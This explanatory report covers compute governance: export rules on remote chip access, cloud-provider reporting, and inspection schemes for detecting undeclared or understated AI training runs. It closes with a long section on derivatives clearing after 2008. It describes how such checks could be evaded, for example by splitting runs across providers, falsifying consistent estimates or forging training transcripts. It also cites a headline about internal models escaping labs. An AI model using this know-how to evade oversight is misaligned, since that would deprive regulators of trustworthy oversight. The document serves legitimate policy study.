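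The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a chip seller must now obtain a data centre's own know-your-customer checks, including whether Chinese or other restricted owners directly or indirectly control any of the data centre's customers. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS will presume that the seller knew about a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule extends to a data centre whose customer is training advanced models for a Chinese company, even if that customer is from an unrestricted country.

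The duty continues after the sale. An operator whose data centre bought its chips for local customers must apply to BIS before renting a large number of them to a Chinese company. Operators already serving such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will decide each application on its merits and is taking public comments on the rule until 19 January, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

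One notable exception covers computing power that a company uses only to recommend products or content, as online shops and social media companies do, but the exporter must file a report with BIS to use it. American companies that operate data centres abroad get no exemption. As written, the rule does not apply to data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported their chips. It would therefore not cover a Chinese company that rented 30,000 H100s in Texas, although the 2024 proposal would have made the cloud company report any run above 10^26 operations.

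### What 12 million units can train

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them are just over the threshold. The combined speed of the chips at the threshold, using 16-bit numbers, is:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations per second

At 40% utilisation they would perform 3 × 10^17 operations per second. The time they would need to reach the two thresholds most common in AI law is:

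10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) = 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 386 days

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) = 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about 10.6 years

A Chinese company that stayed just within the limit could train one model a year at roughly the EU's threshold. It would need more than a decade to reach 10^26 operations, by which time its chips would be obsolete. The imaginary developer's cluster is about 40 times larger.

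BIS clearly chose this number to limit how much American computing power Chinese companies can rent for any purpose, not to find frontier training runs. The rule therefore counts the capacity they can use, not the operations they perform. A Chinese company that used 800 H100s only to run a chatbot would be over the limit. If a British developer trained a model on 30,000 H100s in Japan, the remote-access rule would not require anyone to tell BIS about the run. The checks that data centres now have to carry out could support a register of runs later, since they establish who is renting the chips, but at present they cover the customer's nationality and not what it plans to do with the chips.

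Until now, the limit that mattered to many operators was a percentage. BIS maintains that a 2023 rule has always barred Chinese companies from using more than half of a foreign data centre's computing power, and it has invited companies that exceeded that share to report themselves. Nvidia had reportedly told its cloud partners to keep Chinese customers to 49% of new business. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, 49% is 4,900 chips, more than six times the new threshold.

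Lawyers doubt that BIS has the authority for all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. The rule's legal basis is probably strongest where it bars an American company from shipping a chip and weakest where it restricts what a Malaysian operator may do with chips it already owns.

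### Malaysia's disclosures

Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 are operating. Most shipments of advanced American chips to five countries (Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) now need a licence. American companies can still send chips to their own facilities in Malaysia without one, but their suppliers must give BIS monthly reports with the number of chips, the product and the companies involved.

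The Malaysian government plans a law that would require data centres to disclose who operates them, where they are, how much electricity they use and how many AI chips they import. It expects to put the law to Parliament in 2027. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that the investment and trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, says some companies have rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and then re-exported them.

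"We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told Parliament on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked Washington for a list of the importers. His ministry also lacks details of the data centres' Chinese customers, although the operators serving the largest of these customers have only until February to apply for American licences.

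Electricity use is only a rough guide to a site's computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that an H100 can draw 700 watts and a newer B200 1,000 watts, that neither always draws its maximum, and that cooling and other equipment also use power. Even if officials knew that a site's chips drew seven megawatts at full power, they could not tell whether it had 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s, and the B200s would have about 60% more computing power. Inspectors would have to count the chips or track them individually.

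Some operators cannot name the users of the chips they house. A colocation operator rents out space, power and cooling to tenants, who bring their own chips and may rent them to somebody else. Before November, such operators could assume that export controls mainly concerned their tenants. Now a chip seller may refuse to supply a site whose operator cannot say who is using it.

### A run divided among several providers

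A developer could hide the total computation used in a run by dividing it between two cloud companies. Developers prefer to train on a single large cluster, but they could still split a run by using one company's cluster after the other's. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record how fast a customer computes as well as the total. A cloud company that hosted half of the imaginary run would count fewer than 5 × 10^25 operations, but it would still see one customer using 30,000 chips at once.

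Providers could compare their customer lists, but American antitrust law restricts what competitors may tell each other. The government has previously assured companies that they may share information about cyberattacks. Egan and Heim find this somewhat encouraging and recommend similar guidance for compute. Providers could also use a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest.

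It would probably be simpler for each provider to report to a government office that adds up the figures. Providers would have to report customers well below the threshold for a single run, or the office would miss runs split into smaller parts. That would mean more reports about ordinary customers, a problem banks already have on a much larger scale.

### Customers' secrets

Cloud companies promise their customers confidentiality, and some now sell "confidential computing", in which the hardware encrypts a job so that even the provider cannot read it. A provider could still report the chips and hours a job used, because the encryption would not affect billing records. The same hardware might even help with reporting, because it could let a customer prove one fact about a job, such as which data it used, without revealing anything else. Engineers have not yet fully tested this use in commercial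 data centres.

Foreign customers have more reason to worry, because a provider's home government may demand whatever the provider records. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Those cases concerned individuals, whom privacy law protects much more strongly than companies, but a European AI developer may be just as unwilling to let an American office know when it is training a model. Heim and colleagues suggest that an American provider could report a customer from an allied country to that country's own government, which could then share some of the information with Washington.

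### Providers with a stake in the customer

The companies best placed to check on developers are often their owners, investors or competitors. Google trains its own models in its own data centres. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and all three rent computing power to the developers they have backed. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and developer with such ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, since both profit if the model is finished quickly. A provider would also be slow to cut off a customer whose failure would reduce the value of the provider's investment.

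Monitoring also creates a problem when a cloud provider competes with its customers. If the law made Google examine Anthropic's computing jobs closely enough to classify them, Google would learn when a rival was training and on how many chips. Anthropic could reasonably object, even if Google reported everything accurately. A provider in this position should collect no more information than the law requires and keep that information from the staff who build its own models.

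Heim and colleagues propose extra outside scrutiny for linked companies, protection for whistleblowers and, in the longer term, licensing providers, with rules on their independence from customers. They also mention using antitrust law to limit the partnerships. Outside scrutiny is the most practical of these, because an auditor can compare a provider's reports with its bills, whereas breaking up the partnerships would mean undoing investments worth many billions of dollars. Heim and colleagues would also apply the duties to companies that use their own chips, although these companies would be reporting on themselves, as developers do now.

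### Providers abroad

If only one country imposed these duties, some customers would move to providers elsewhere, especially those with something to hide. The same problem arose with banks, so in 1989 governments founded the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards on money laundering and lists countries that fail to meet them. Egan and Heim would like a similar body for compute. It would be harder to create, because almost every government wants to stop terrorists from moving money, but some would be glad to use looser rules to attract AI companies.

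Heim and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the United States could use its control over advanced chips as leverage by selling them only to countries that supervised their cloud providers. The November 2026 rule applies similar pressure to individual companies. A data centre in Johor with no American owner, customer or office still has to check who its customers are if it wants to keep buying Nvidia's chips. The pressure works only on operators that need American technology. Malaysia's disclosure law will exclude chips that the United States does not control, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), and Johari has told operators they can keep using those chips as usual.

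## Checking declared runs and finding undeclared ones

A dishonest developer could understate the size of a training run, for example by reporting 9 × 10^24 operations when the true figure was 9.6 × 10^25, or it could fail to report the run at all. Erben and colleagues treat these as separate problems. An official who doubts a declared figure can examine the declaration and question the company, but one who suspects an undeclared run must first find out who had enough chips to carry it out.

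### Checking a declared figure

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers estimate training compute twice, once from the number of parameters and training tokens, and once from the number of chips and the hours they ran. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, but a gap of more than a factor of ten would be evidence that the developer had broken the rules.

Officials could make a third estimate from the run's electricity use, which the AI Act already requires developers to document. If each H100 and its share of the server draw roughly a kilowatt, the imaginary run would use about 68 million kilowatt-hours. A developer that understated its compute tenfold would have to report less than seven million kilowatt-hours to match.

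All these figures come from the developer, which could falsify them so that they agree with each other, so officials also need a record from someone else, such as the cloud provider's count of chip-hours. About three-quarters of the world's data centres are outside Europe, where the Commission would struggle to compel anyone to hand over records. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that developers voluntarily ask their providers for the data as proof of compliance.

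Officials could also check a company's report against the finished model. If the model performed far better than others with the same reported compute, they could ask why. Epoch AI's method of inferring compute from benchmark scores is probably accurate enough to detect tenfold underreporting. It would not detect a company that reported 9 × 10^24 operations when it had used 1.2 × 10^25, and companies just above the threshold have the most to gain from underreporting by a small amount.

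### Looking for missing runs

To find undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues would start with the companies that have enough chips for one. Cloud providers could identify their largest customers, and regulators could keep a map of large clusters and their owners. Some of this information is public because companies often publicize their chips (Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s). Chip sellers could also report large sales, which would help regulators find developers that own their chips and have no cloud provider to report on them.

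A map of clusters, like a list of compute contracts, shows only who could have trained a large model. Benchmark scores could narrow the search, but only for models that outsiders can test.

Employees are probably the best source on unreleased models. An engineer working on a run knows about it from the first day, whoever owns the chips. Relying on employees requires no new technology, and it requires little new law because the AI Act already applies the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report violations. Erben and colleagues would use satellite images and other intelligence only as a last resort, for companies that officials suspect of persistent fraud.

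### Shavit's scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system that would address both problems at once. Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. A government could use the system to check companies, or one state could use it to check another. It has five parts:

1. **A directory of chip owners.** Each AI chip has a permanent serial number, and a group of governments tracks it from the factory to its final owner. If a chip goes missing on the way, its last recorded holder is responsible.
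2. **Snapshots.** At random moments, software built into the chip briefly pauses it and copies the weights in its memory to the developer's own storage. The software also computes a hash, a short code that would almost certainly be different if anyone changed the copy. Inspectors get the hash, while the weights stay with the developer.
3. **A training transcript.** The developer keeps a record of each run, including the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and copies of the full weights from regular intervals.
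4. **A partial re-run.** Inspectors choose a few short segments of the transcript. They start from one saved copy of the weights, train on the listed data, and check that the result is close to the next saved copy. It will not match exactly, because chips introduce small random differences.
5. **Random inspections.** Inspectors visit a sample of chips, or have them sent to a neutral site. They check the serial numbers, collect the hashes, and look for signs of tampering.

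The developer has to produce a transcript for every snapshot the inspectors find. The transcript should reveal the true amount of compute if the developer declared a false one. If the developer concealed the run, it could not produce an honest transcript without disclosing it.

To protect trade secrets, the re-run would take place on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides have checked and that has no connection to the outside world. The re-run would use the developer's data and weights, but only the test result would leave the cluster.

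### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors do not need to visit every chip, because a large run leaves traces on thousands of them. Let f be the share of an owner's chips that took part in the run, and n the number of chips inspected. Each inspection has a probability of 1 − f of picking a chip that was not involved, so:

chance of catching the run = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If the run used 1% of the chips, 299 inspections would give a 95% chance of catching it, since 1 − 0.99^299 ≈ 0.95.

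The formula assumes that the directory lists every chip, that inspectors choose chips at random in a way the owner cannot predict, and that any chip used in the run still holds evidence of it. It also treats each inspection as an independent draw, but inspectors would not pick the same chip twice, which slightly improves their chances.

The number of inspections needed depends on the run's share of the chips and hardly at all on the total number of chips. The imaginary run's 30,000 H100s would be 1% of the chips of an owner with three million. They would be 30% of the chips of an owner with 100,000, and nine inspections would then be enough for a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. The run would use about 0.15% of those, so inspectors sampling from the whole world's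 stock would need about 2,000 inspections for the same chance.

Shavit's formula also accounts for the chance that a chip takes part in a run without saving a snapshot. If each chip saves r snapshots a day on average and the run lasts t days, the chance that a given chip has at least one is 1 − e^(−rt). With one snapshot every ten days and a 30-day run, that chance is 95%. Multiplying f by this figure raises the number of inspections needed from 299 to 314.

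Inspectors also cannot use an early snapshot to prove that the run later passed a legal limit. Shavit therefore guarantees the stated chance of detection only for runs at least twice the limit the inspectors use. To be confident of catching runs of 10^26 operations, inspectors would have to set their limit at 5 × 10^25.

A worldwide system would need a fairly small staff. In 2023 Shavit imagined a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90% chance of catching any run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. With 20 million chips, the staff would double to about 460, but only about 46 would be needed if they looked only for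 runs of 10^26 operations.

### What the scheme still lacks

The partial re-run is the least certain step. A developer might construct a false transcript that passes the test, and researchers have already fooled earlier versions of the method. Shavit left the design of a provably secure version to future work. One safeguard would be to have developers submit a hash of their settings and data before training, when they cannot yet know which weights the snapshots will capture. Developers now rely on reinforcement learning far more than they did in 2023, and this safeguard does not work well for it because the model generates much of its data during the run.

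The snapshots would also need secure software on every chip, and companies have already bought millions of chips without it. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology for the full scheme was not yet available. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* similarly rated proof of training as a method that still needs research.

It gave the same rating to tamper-resistant meters that count a chip's operations. Nvidia designed the H100's existing counters for debugging, so they would be weak evidence against an owner determined to cheat. The paper cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure features, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years. If the companies started now, the meters would become widespread between 2032 and 2034.

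### Checks between states

A government can fine or prosecute a company that lies to it, but a government that lies to another government may have its intelligence services helping to hide the evidence. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) look for methods that could work even against such a government. They divide undeclared computing into unlisted work at a known data centre and work at a hidden one. An agreement depends on its weakest check, because a government that cheats will choose whichever violation is hardest to detect.

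They propose six layers of verification, each of which might eventually be enough to check compliance by itself. Three use technology: security features inside AI chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The table compares these and the other methods.

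| Method | Is it ready? | What it reveals to the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing a developer's own estimates | Yes | The size of the model and dataset, and the number of chips |
| Cloud providers' billing records | Yes, where the law gives access | The customer's name and chip-hours, but no code or data |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Yes, but nobody knows how reliable they would be | Whatever staff disclose, within agreed limits on the questions |
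| Visits to count and identify chips | Yes | The layout and capacity of the data centre |
| A register of chip owners | Soon for new chips, harder for old ones | Who owns how many chips, and where |
| Re-running parts of a training run | No, it needs research and a trusted cluster | Ideally only whether the run passed |
| Power sensors | No, they need new devices and better analysis | Patterns of power use, but no code or data |
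| Devices that record data between chips | No, they need new hardware | Potentially the model and data, unless the analysis is sealed off |
| Security features inside chips | Only in limited and possibly hackable versions | Ideally only whether the work complied |

The methods that depend on people are ready to use because they are simple. A frontier model also has many potential witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 for Gemini. But a state could staff a secret project with a much smaller, carefully chosen group, and Baker and colleagues warn that teams may shrink anyway as AI takes over more of the engineering.

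Security features inside chips could allow the most precise checks while revealing the least information. The UK's AI Security Institute has used early versions in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests. But if inspectors found a flaw they could not repair, the owners might have to replace the chips, which Baker and colleagues estimate would cost $120 billion for four million H100s. Separate sensors would be less precise, but companies could add them to the chips they already have.

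### Accounting for every chip-hour

Inspectors could ask the operator of a known data centre to account for all the computing done there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this compute accounting. The operator shows that too little computing remains for a forbidden run after subtracting all the work the inspectors have verified, so it does not have to prove directly that it never trained a forbidden model.

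The hypothetical developer has 263 million chip-hours under contract, and a secret run of 10^25 operations would need only about seven million chip-hours. To rule one out, inspectors would have to verify more than 97% of the developer's chip-hours, including those used for experiments and serving users. Ruling out a second run of 10^26 operations would be much easier, because the developer could leave up to 70 million chip-hours unexplained.

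*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that secure hardware could issue a receipt for each job. A developer could then combine its receipts to prove that it had trained nothing above a threshold, without revealing what it had trained.

Two papers from 2026 propose ways to do some of this without relying on the AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes hashing and time-stamping all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. If inspectors later had doubts, the operator would have to show that its declared jobs matched the hashes.

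*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) tested whether the electric current a chip draws matches recordings of its declared work. The check worked when the recordings covered every declared job, but it could fail without warning when they left one out. An alarm shows only that a chip is doing something undeclared, which might be unrelated to AI, such as a weather simulation. The paper adds that inspectors can estimate hidden computing from power use much more precisely once they can re-run the declared work, so honest declarations help them detect false ones.

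### A register shared between states

None of these checks helps with a data centre that inspectors do not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying agreements on AI and concluded that finding hidden computing power is the part most likely to fail. Seven of the eight proposals include a register of where chips are.

Such a register would be easiest to build for new chips. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced ones, and only three companies make the fast memory they need, so inspectors could count chips as they left a handful of factories. Sellers and buyers could both report each transfer, as both parties to a swap do under some financial rules, and inspectors could investigate any mismatch.

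Chips already in use are harder to trace. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, but the large data centres it has catalogued hold only about 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is more than 30 times the number the imaginary run uses, although nobody has shown that they are all in one place or under one owner.

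Satellites can find the largest sites. In one test, a program that searches satellite images found every data centre that used more than ten megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would reach the EU's threshold in about a month and 10^26 operations in about ten months. Intelligence agencies may do better than the program did in this single public test, but a site would be harder to find if a state were actively hiding it.

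This matters more under stricter agreements. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement led by the United States and China to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, which no satellite could detect. Two of the other proposals would ban runs only above 10^27. Inspectors would be much more likely to enforce that limit successfully, but it would allow runs ten times as large as New York's threshold.

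States would also have to trust the register. Governments that compiled their own entries could leave out their secret projects. Shavit suggests that an international group monitor the factories for everyone, as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites for its members. Governments might object to revealing where their data centres are, since an enemy could use the list to choose targets. But Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They add that a data centre's location is worth much less to a competitor than the model inside it.

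### Tools for slowing down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By 2 August it had 1,324 signatures, including those of Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Willison (2026). The signatories warn that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

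The letter argues that the world may need a slowdown and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. It does not ask for a slowdown now. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* concludes that companies and countries would need a way to check that everyone else was keeping to any agreement to slow down. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to the work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said society might need time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

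A register of large training runs would provide only part of what the signatories want. An AI system that does research spends much of its time writing code, running small experiments and reading the results, and none of this requires a run above 10^26 operations. Amodei's proposed waiting period between models would be especially hard to check, because inspectors would have to know what the company was using its model for. Compute accounting could help, because it covers all of a data centre's work, but it would have to distinguish a model answering customers from the same model designing its successor.

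If governments wanted to slow AI development in 2027, they would have to rely mainly on developers' reports, cloud records, visits to data centres and conversations with staff. These might be enough for large runs at known sites in countries that cooperate. Developers could also start preparing evidence for stronger checks, for example by publishing hashes of their training transcripts, as Shavit suggested in 2023. A published hash would let an inspector detect later changes to the transcript, but it would not prove that the company had trained nothing else.

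## How swaps were moved to central counterparties after 2008

Before 2008, banks arranged most of their swaps privately, and each side bore the risk that the other would fail to pay. In an interest-rate swap, one party pays a fixed rate on an agreed sum and the other pays a rate that follows the market. In a credit default swap, the seller collects a regular fee and compensates the buyer if a named borrower defaults. The agreed sum, called the notional, is used only to calculate the payments. According to *Central Clearing of OTC Derivatives*, the notional value of all privately negotiated derivatives was $508 trillion in June 2007, including $381 trillion on interest rates and $51 trillion on credit. The amounts at risk were far smaller, but no regulator knew which firms would bear the losses if a large dealer failed.

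### Lehman and AIG

Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. It had a portfolio of interest-rate swaps at the London clearing house LCH.Clearnet, which then cleared about half of all such swaps between banks. LCH.Clearnet's *$9 trillion Lehman OTC interest rate swap default successfully resolved* (2008) reports that the portfolio contained 66,390 trades in five major currencies. De Terán (2008), writing in Financial News, described the default as the biggest and most complex that a clearing house had ever handled.

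Traders lent by the member banks joined the clearing house's risk staff on the day Lehman defaulted, under strict confidentiality rules. They bought and sold other swaps to offset most of the Lehman portfolio's interest-rate exposure, and adjusted these hedges daily. Between 24 September and 3 October, LCH.Clearnet auctioned the portfolio to its members, one currency at a time. The losses were smaller than the collateral Lehman had posted, so the other members paid nothing. This is the clearing house's own account, but it would have had difficulty hiding a shortfall from the banks that would have had to cover it.

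Lehman's bilateral counterparties had to close out their own contracts, work out what they had lost and claim it from the bankrupt estate. Some of the resulting disputes lasted for years.

The insurer AIG had sold credit default swaps on mortgage-backed securities, mostly to banks. The contracts let the buyers demand more collateral as the securities lost value or AIG's credit rating fell. In September 2008 AIG could not meet these demands, and the day after Lehman's bankruptcy the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

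AIG is a weaker example than Lehman of the need for clearing, though supporters often cite it. In Stanford GSB's *Credit Default Swap Clearing Plan Won't Work* (2009), the economist Darrell Duffie points out that clearing houses can clear only standard contracts, and most of AIG's were not standard. AIG's collapse was a better argument for requiring collateral on bilateral contracts from the start and for telling regulators how much protection one company had sold. Duffie also warns against expecting clearing to make the market transparent, since most information about a default swap stays confidential even after a clearing house takes it on.

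Politicians turned to clearing quickly. In January 2009, Pirrong wrote in *The Economics of Clearing in Derivatives Markets* that the failures of Bear Stearns, Lehman and AIG had made politicians more concerned about credit derivatives. That September, G20 leaders agreed in Pittsburgh that central counterparties should clear all standardised over-the-counter derivatives by the end of 2012.

The United States wrote the commitment into the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the EU into the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) of 2012. Both missed the deadline, with the first American clearing requirements taking effect in March 2013 and the first European ones in June 2016. The reforms also set higher capital and margin requirements for uncleared derivatives, partly to make clearing the cheaper choice, as Ghamami and Glasserman explain in *Does OTC Derivatives Reform Incentivize Central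 Clearing?*

### Novation and netting

Two banks that want to clear a swap first agree on its terms with each other. The clearing house then replaces their contract with two new ones, a step known as novation. If Bank X was paying a fixed rate to Bank Y, Bank X now pays the clearing house, and the clearing house pays Bank Y on the same terms. The clearing house therefore neither gains nor loses when interest rates move, but it can lose money if a member stops paying.

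Novation makes multilateral netting possible. Suppose A owes B 100, B owes C 90, and C owes A 80.

| Firm | Owes | Is owed | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | Pays 20 |
| B | 90 | 100 | Receives 10 |
| C | 80 | 90 | Receives 10 |

The gross debts total 270. Each pair of firms has a debt in only one direction, so bilateral netting would not reduce the total. Once all three deal with the clearing house, A pays it 20, and it pays B and C 10 each.

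Without a clearing house, if A failed, B could lose 100 while still owing C 90. B might then fail too, and C would lose money because of a firm it had never dealt with. With clearing, B and C would each receive their 10 on time, and the clearing house would have to cover the 20.

Netting only redistributes the losses from A's default. Suppose A also owes a supplier 100, and its only asset is the 80 due from C. Without clearing, C pays the 80 to A's estate, which gives 40 each to B and the supplier, so each loses 60. With clearing, the whole 80 goes towards A's debt to B, so the clearing house loses 20 and the supplier loses 100. The total loss is 120 in both cases. Clearing protects the other dealers partly at the expense of A's remaining creditors, which benefits the financial system only if those creditors can bear the loss more safely than the dealers could.

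### Margin and the default fund

The clearing house collects two kinds of margin. The first, variation margin, settles each day's gains and losses. If a bank has agreed to pay a fixed 4% on $100 million for five years, and the market rate for new five-year swaps falls to 3.9%, its contract loses about $450,000 in value. The bank pays that amount to the clearing house, which passes it to the party on the other side. Because losses are paid daily, a large debt cannot build up unnoticed the way one did at AIG.

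Initial margin is a deposit against losses that could arise after a member's last payment, while the clearing house disposes of the member's contracts. American rules require the clearing house to assume that disposing of interest-rate and credit swaps will take at least five days, and the deposit must cover the loss in at least 99% of such periods. The Lehman auctions ended 18 days after the default, but the early hedges had removed much of the risk by then.

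Members also pay into a default fund, which covers losses beyond the failed member's own deposits. The largest clearing houses must hold enough to survive the failure of their two biggest members in extreme but plausible conditions. When a member fails, the clearing house normally draws on money in this order:

1. the failed member's initial margin
2. the failed member's contribution to the default fund
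3. a set amount of the clearing house's own capital
4. the other members' contributions to the default fund
5. further cash that its rules let it demand from the surviving members

If that is still not enough, most clearing houses can reduce the payments due to members whose contracts have gained value, or cancel contracts. The clearing house puts its own capital at risk before the other members' money so that it has a reason to set margins carefully. Members have a reason to watch whom it admits, because they may have to pay for each other's mistakes.

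### When clearing increases exposure

According to Pirrong, one of the main justifications for the mandates was the belief that clearing reduces exposures through more extensive netting. This is true if dealers clear everything in one place, but if they clear only one kind of contract, they also lose some netting. Suppose A owes B 100 on interest-rate swaps, and B owes A 90 on credit swaps. If both contracts are bilateral, the debts offset each other and B has only 10 at risk if A fails. If the firms move the credit swaps to a clearing house, B has the full 100 at risk, and A has a separate claim of 90 on the clearing house.

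Duffie and Zhu (2011), in *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?*, worked out when the loss outweighs the gain. In their simplest model, N dealers trade K classes of contract with each other. The amount one dealer will owe another on each class is normally distributed, with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation for every class, and the amounts for different classes are independent.

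Take the expected exposure of one dealer to another on a single class as one unit. When two dealers net K independent classes against each other, the spread of the total grows with the square root of K, because gains on some classes offset losses on others. A dealer with N − 1 counterparties therefore has an expected exposure of:

without clearing: (N − 1) × √K

If the dealers clear one class, each pair has K − 1 classes left to net. A dealer's position at the clearing house combines N − 1 independent amounts, so its expected size is √(N − 1):

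with one class cleared: (N − 1) × √(K − 1) + √(N − 1)

Clearing lowers the expected exposure only when the second expression is smaller than the first, which works out as:

K < N² ÷ (4(N − 1))

For ten dealers, the right-hand side is 100 ÷ 36, or about 2.8, so clearing one class helps if they trade two classes and hurts if they trade three. With six classes, there would have to be at least 23 dealers for clearing one class to help. The table gives a dealer's expected exposure under four arrangements in a market of ten dealers.

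| Arrangement | Two classes | Three classes |
|---|---|---|
| No clearing | 12.7 | 15.6 |
| One class cleared | 12.0 | 15.7 |
| Every class cleared, each in its own clearing house | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Every class cleared in one clearing house | 4.2 | 5.2 |

Clearing one class out of three raises exposure by less than 1%, while clearing all three together cuts it by two-thirds. The result is therefore mainly an argument against clearing only a small part of the market or dividing it among many clearing houses. Duffie and Zhu prove that separate clearing houses for different classes always leave more exposure than a single one.

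The model's results depend heavily on its assumptions. *Central Clearing of OTC Derivatives*, by Rama Cont and Thomas Kokholm, starts with an example that gives the classes of derivatives realistic sizes. Credit default swaps were only about 7% of the market's gross value, so clearing them alone would give up a lot of netting for a small gain. If a dollar of each class is equally risky, the market would need 461 dealers before clearing credit swaps reduced exposure, far more than it has.

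If credit swaps are three times as risky per dollar as the other classes, however, the number falls to 54, and if the exposures also have a correlation of 10%, it falls to 17. For comparison, LCH.Clearnet's swap service had 38 members at the time. Correlation strengthens the case for clearing because classes that tend to gain and lose value together offset each other less, so dealers lose less netting by clearing. Cont and Kokholm's data suggest that credit swaps were about two and a half times as risky as interest-rate swaps, a ratio they round up to three.

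They then simulated a market of 20 dealers, made up of ten large American dealers with their real portfolios and ten imaginary European copies. They assumed the dealers would clear 90% of interest-rate swaps and 85% of credit swaps. Clearing only the interest-rate swaps reduced total expected exposure by 26%. Adding a separate clearing house for credit swaps brought the reduction to 36%, and using a single clearing house for both brought it to 44%.

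A clearing house for credit swaps alone raised exposure by 2% if the classes were independent and lowered it by 1% if they had a 10% correlation. Cont and Kokholm hardly disagree with Duffie and Zhu on this narrower question. Cont and Kokholm's reply holds because dealers were already clearing interest-rate swaps, by far the largest class.

A later paper, *Does central clearing reduce counterparty risk in realistic financial networks?*, looks at the variance of exposures as well as the average. When a few dealers trade many classes, clearing one class increases both. In some intermediate cases, clearing raises average exposure but reduces the variance, which a regulator who worries mostly about rare, very large losses might accept.

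Netting is a reason to have one enormous clearing house, but its failure would be catastrophic. Cont and Kokholm concede that they cannot assess this danger with their model. Governments also want clearing houses that they can supervise. Since mid-2025 the EU has required some firms to keep active accounts at a clearing house inside the Union, although London's LCH dominates the market. Clarus' *Q1 2026 cleared rates swap volumes and CCP share* (2026) finds that the share of the main euro swaps cleared at Frankfurt's Eurex reached 6.9% in early 2026, its highest ever. A bank that owes money on a contract at LCH and expects money on a matching one at Eurex cannot net the two, so it has to post margin at both.

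### Which contracts have to clear

The G20 leaders never defined "standardised". EMIR tells European regulators to consider three things before they make clearing compulsory:

- how standard the contract's legal terms and processing are
- how much of it firms trade, and how easily they can find a buyer or seller
- whether fair, reliable and generally accepted prices are available

The clearing house needs all of these. It cannot calculate variation margin each evening without a reliable price. It can offset one contract against another only if their terms match closely enough. It also has to sell a failed member's contracts within days, which requires other firms that trade them regularly.

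The Dodd-Frank Act has a similar list. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most American swaps, must consider outstanding amounts, liquidity and pricing data. It must also consider whether clearing houses have the capacity and expertise to clear the contract on its usual terms, how clearing would affect systemic risk and competition, and whether the law is clear about who gets the money if a clearing house or member goes bankrupt. In practice, regulators have required clearing only for contracts that a clearing house was already willing to take. The CFTC began with four common types of interest-rate swap and the main credit default swap indices, which cover many borrowers at once.

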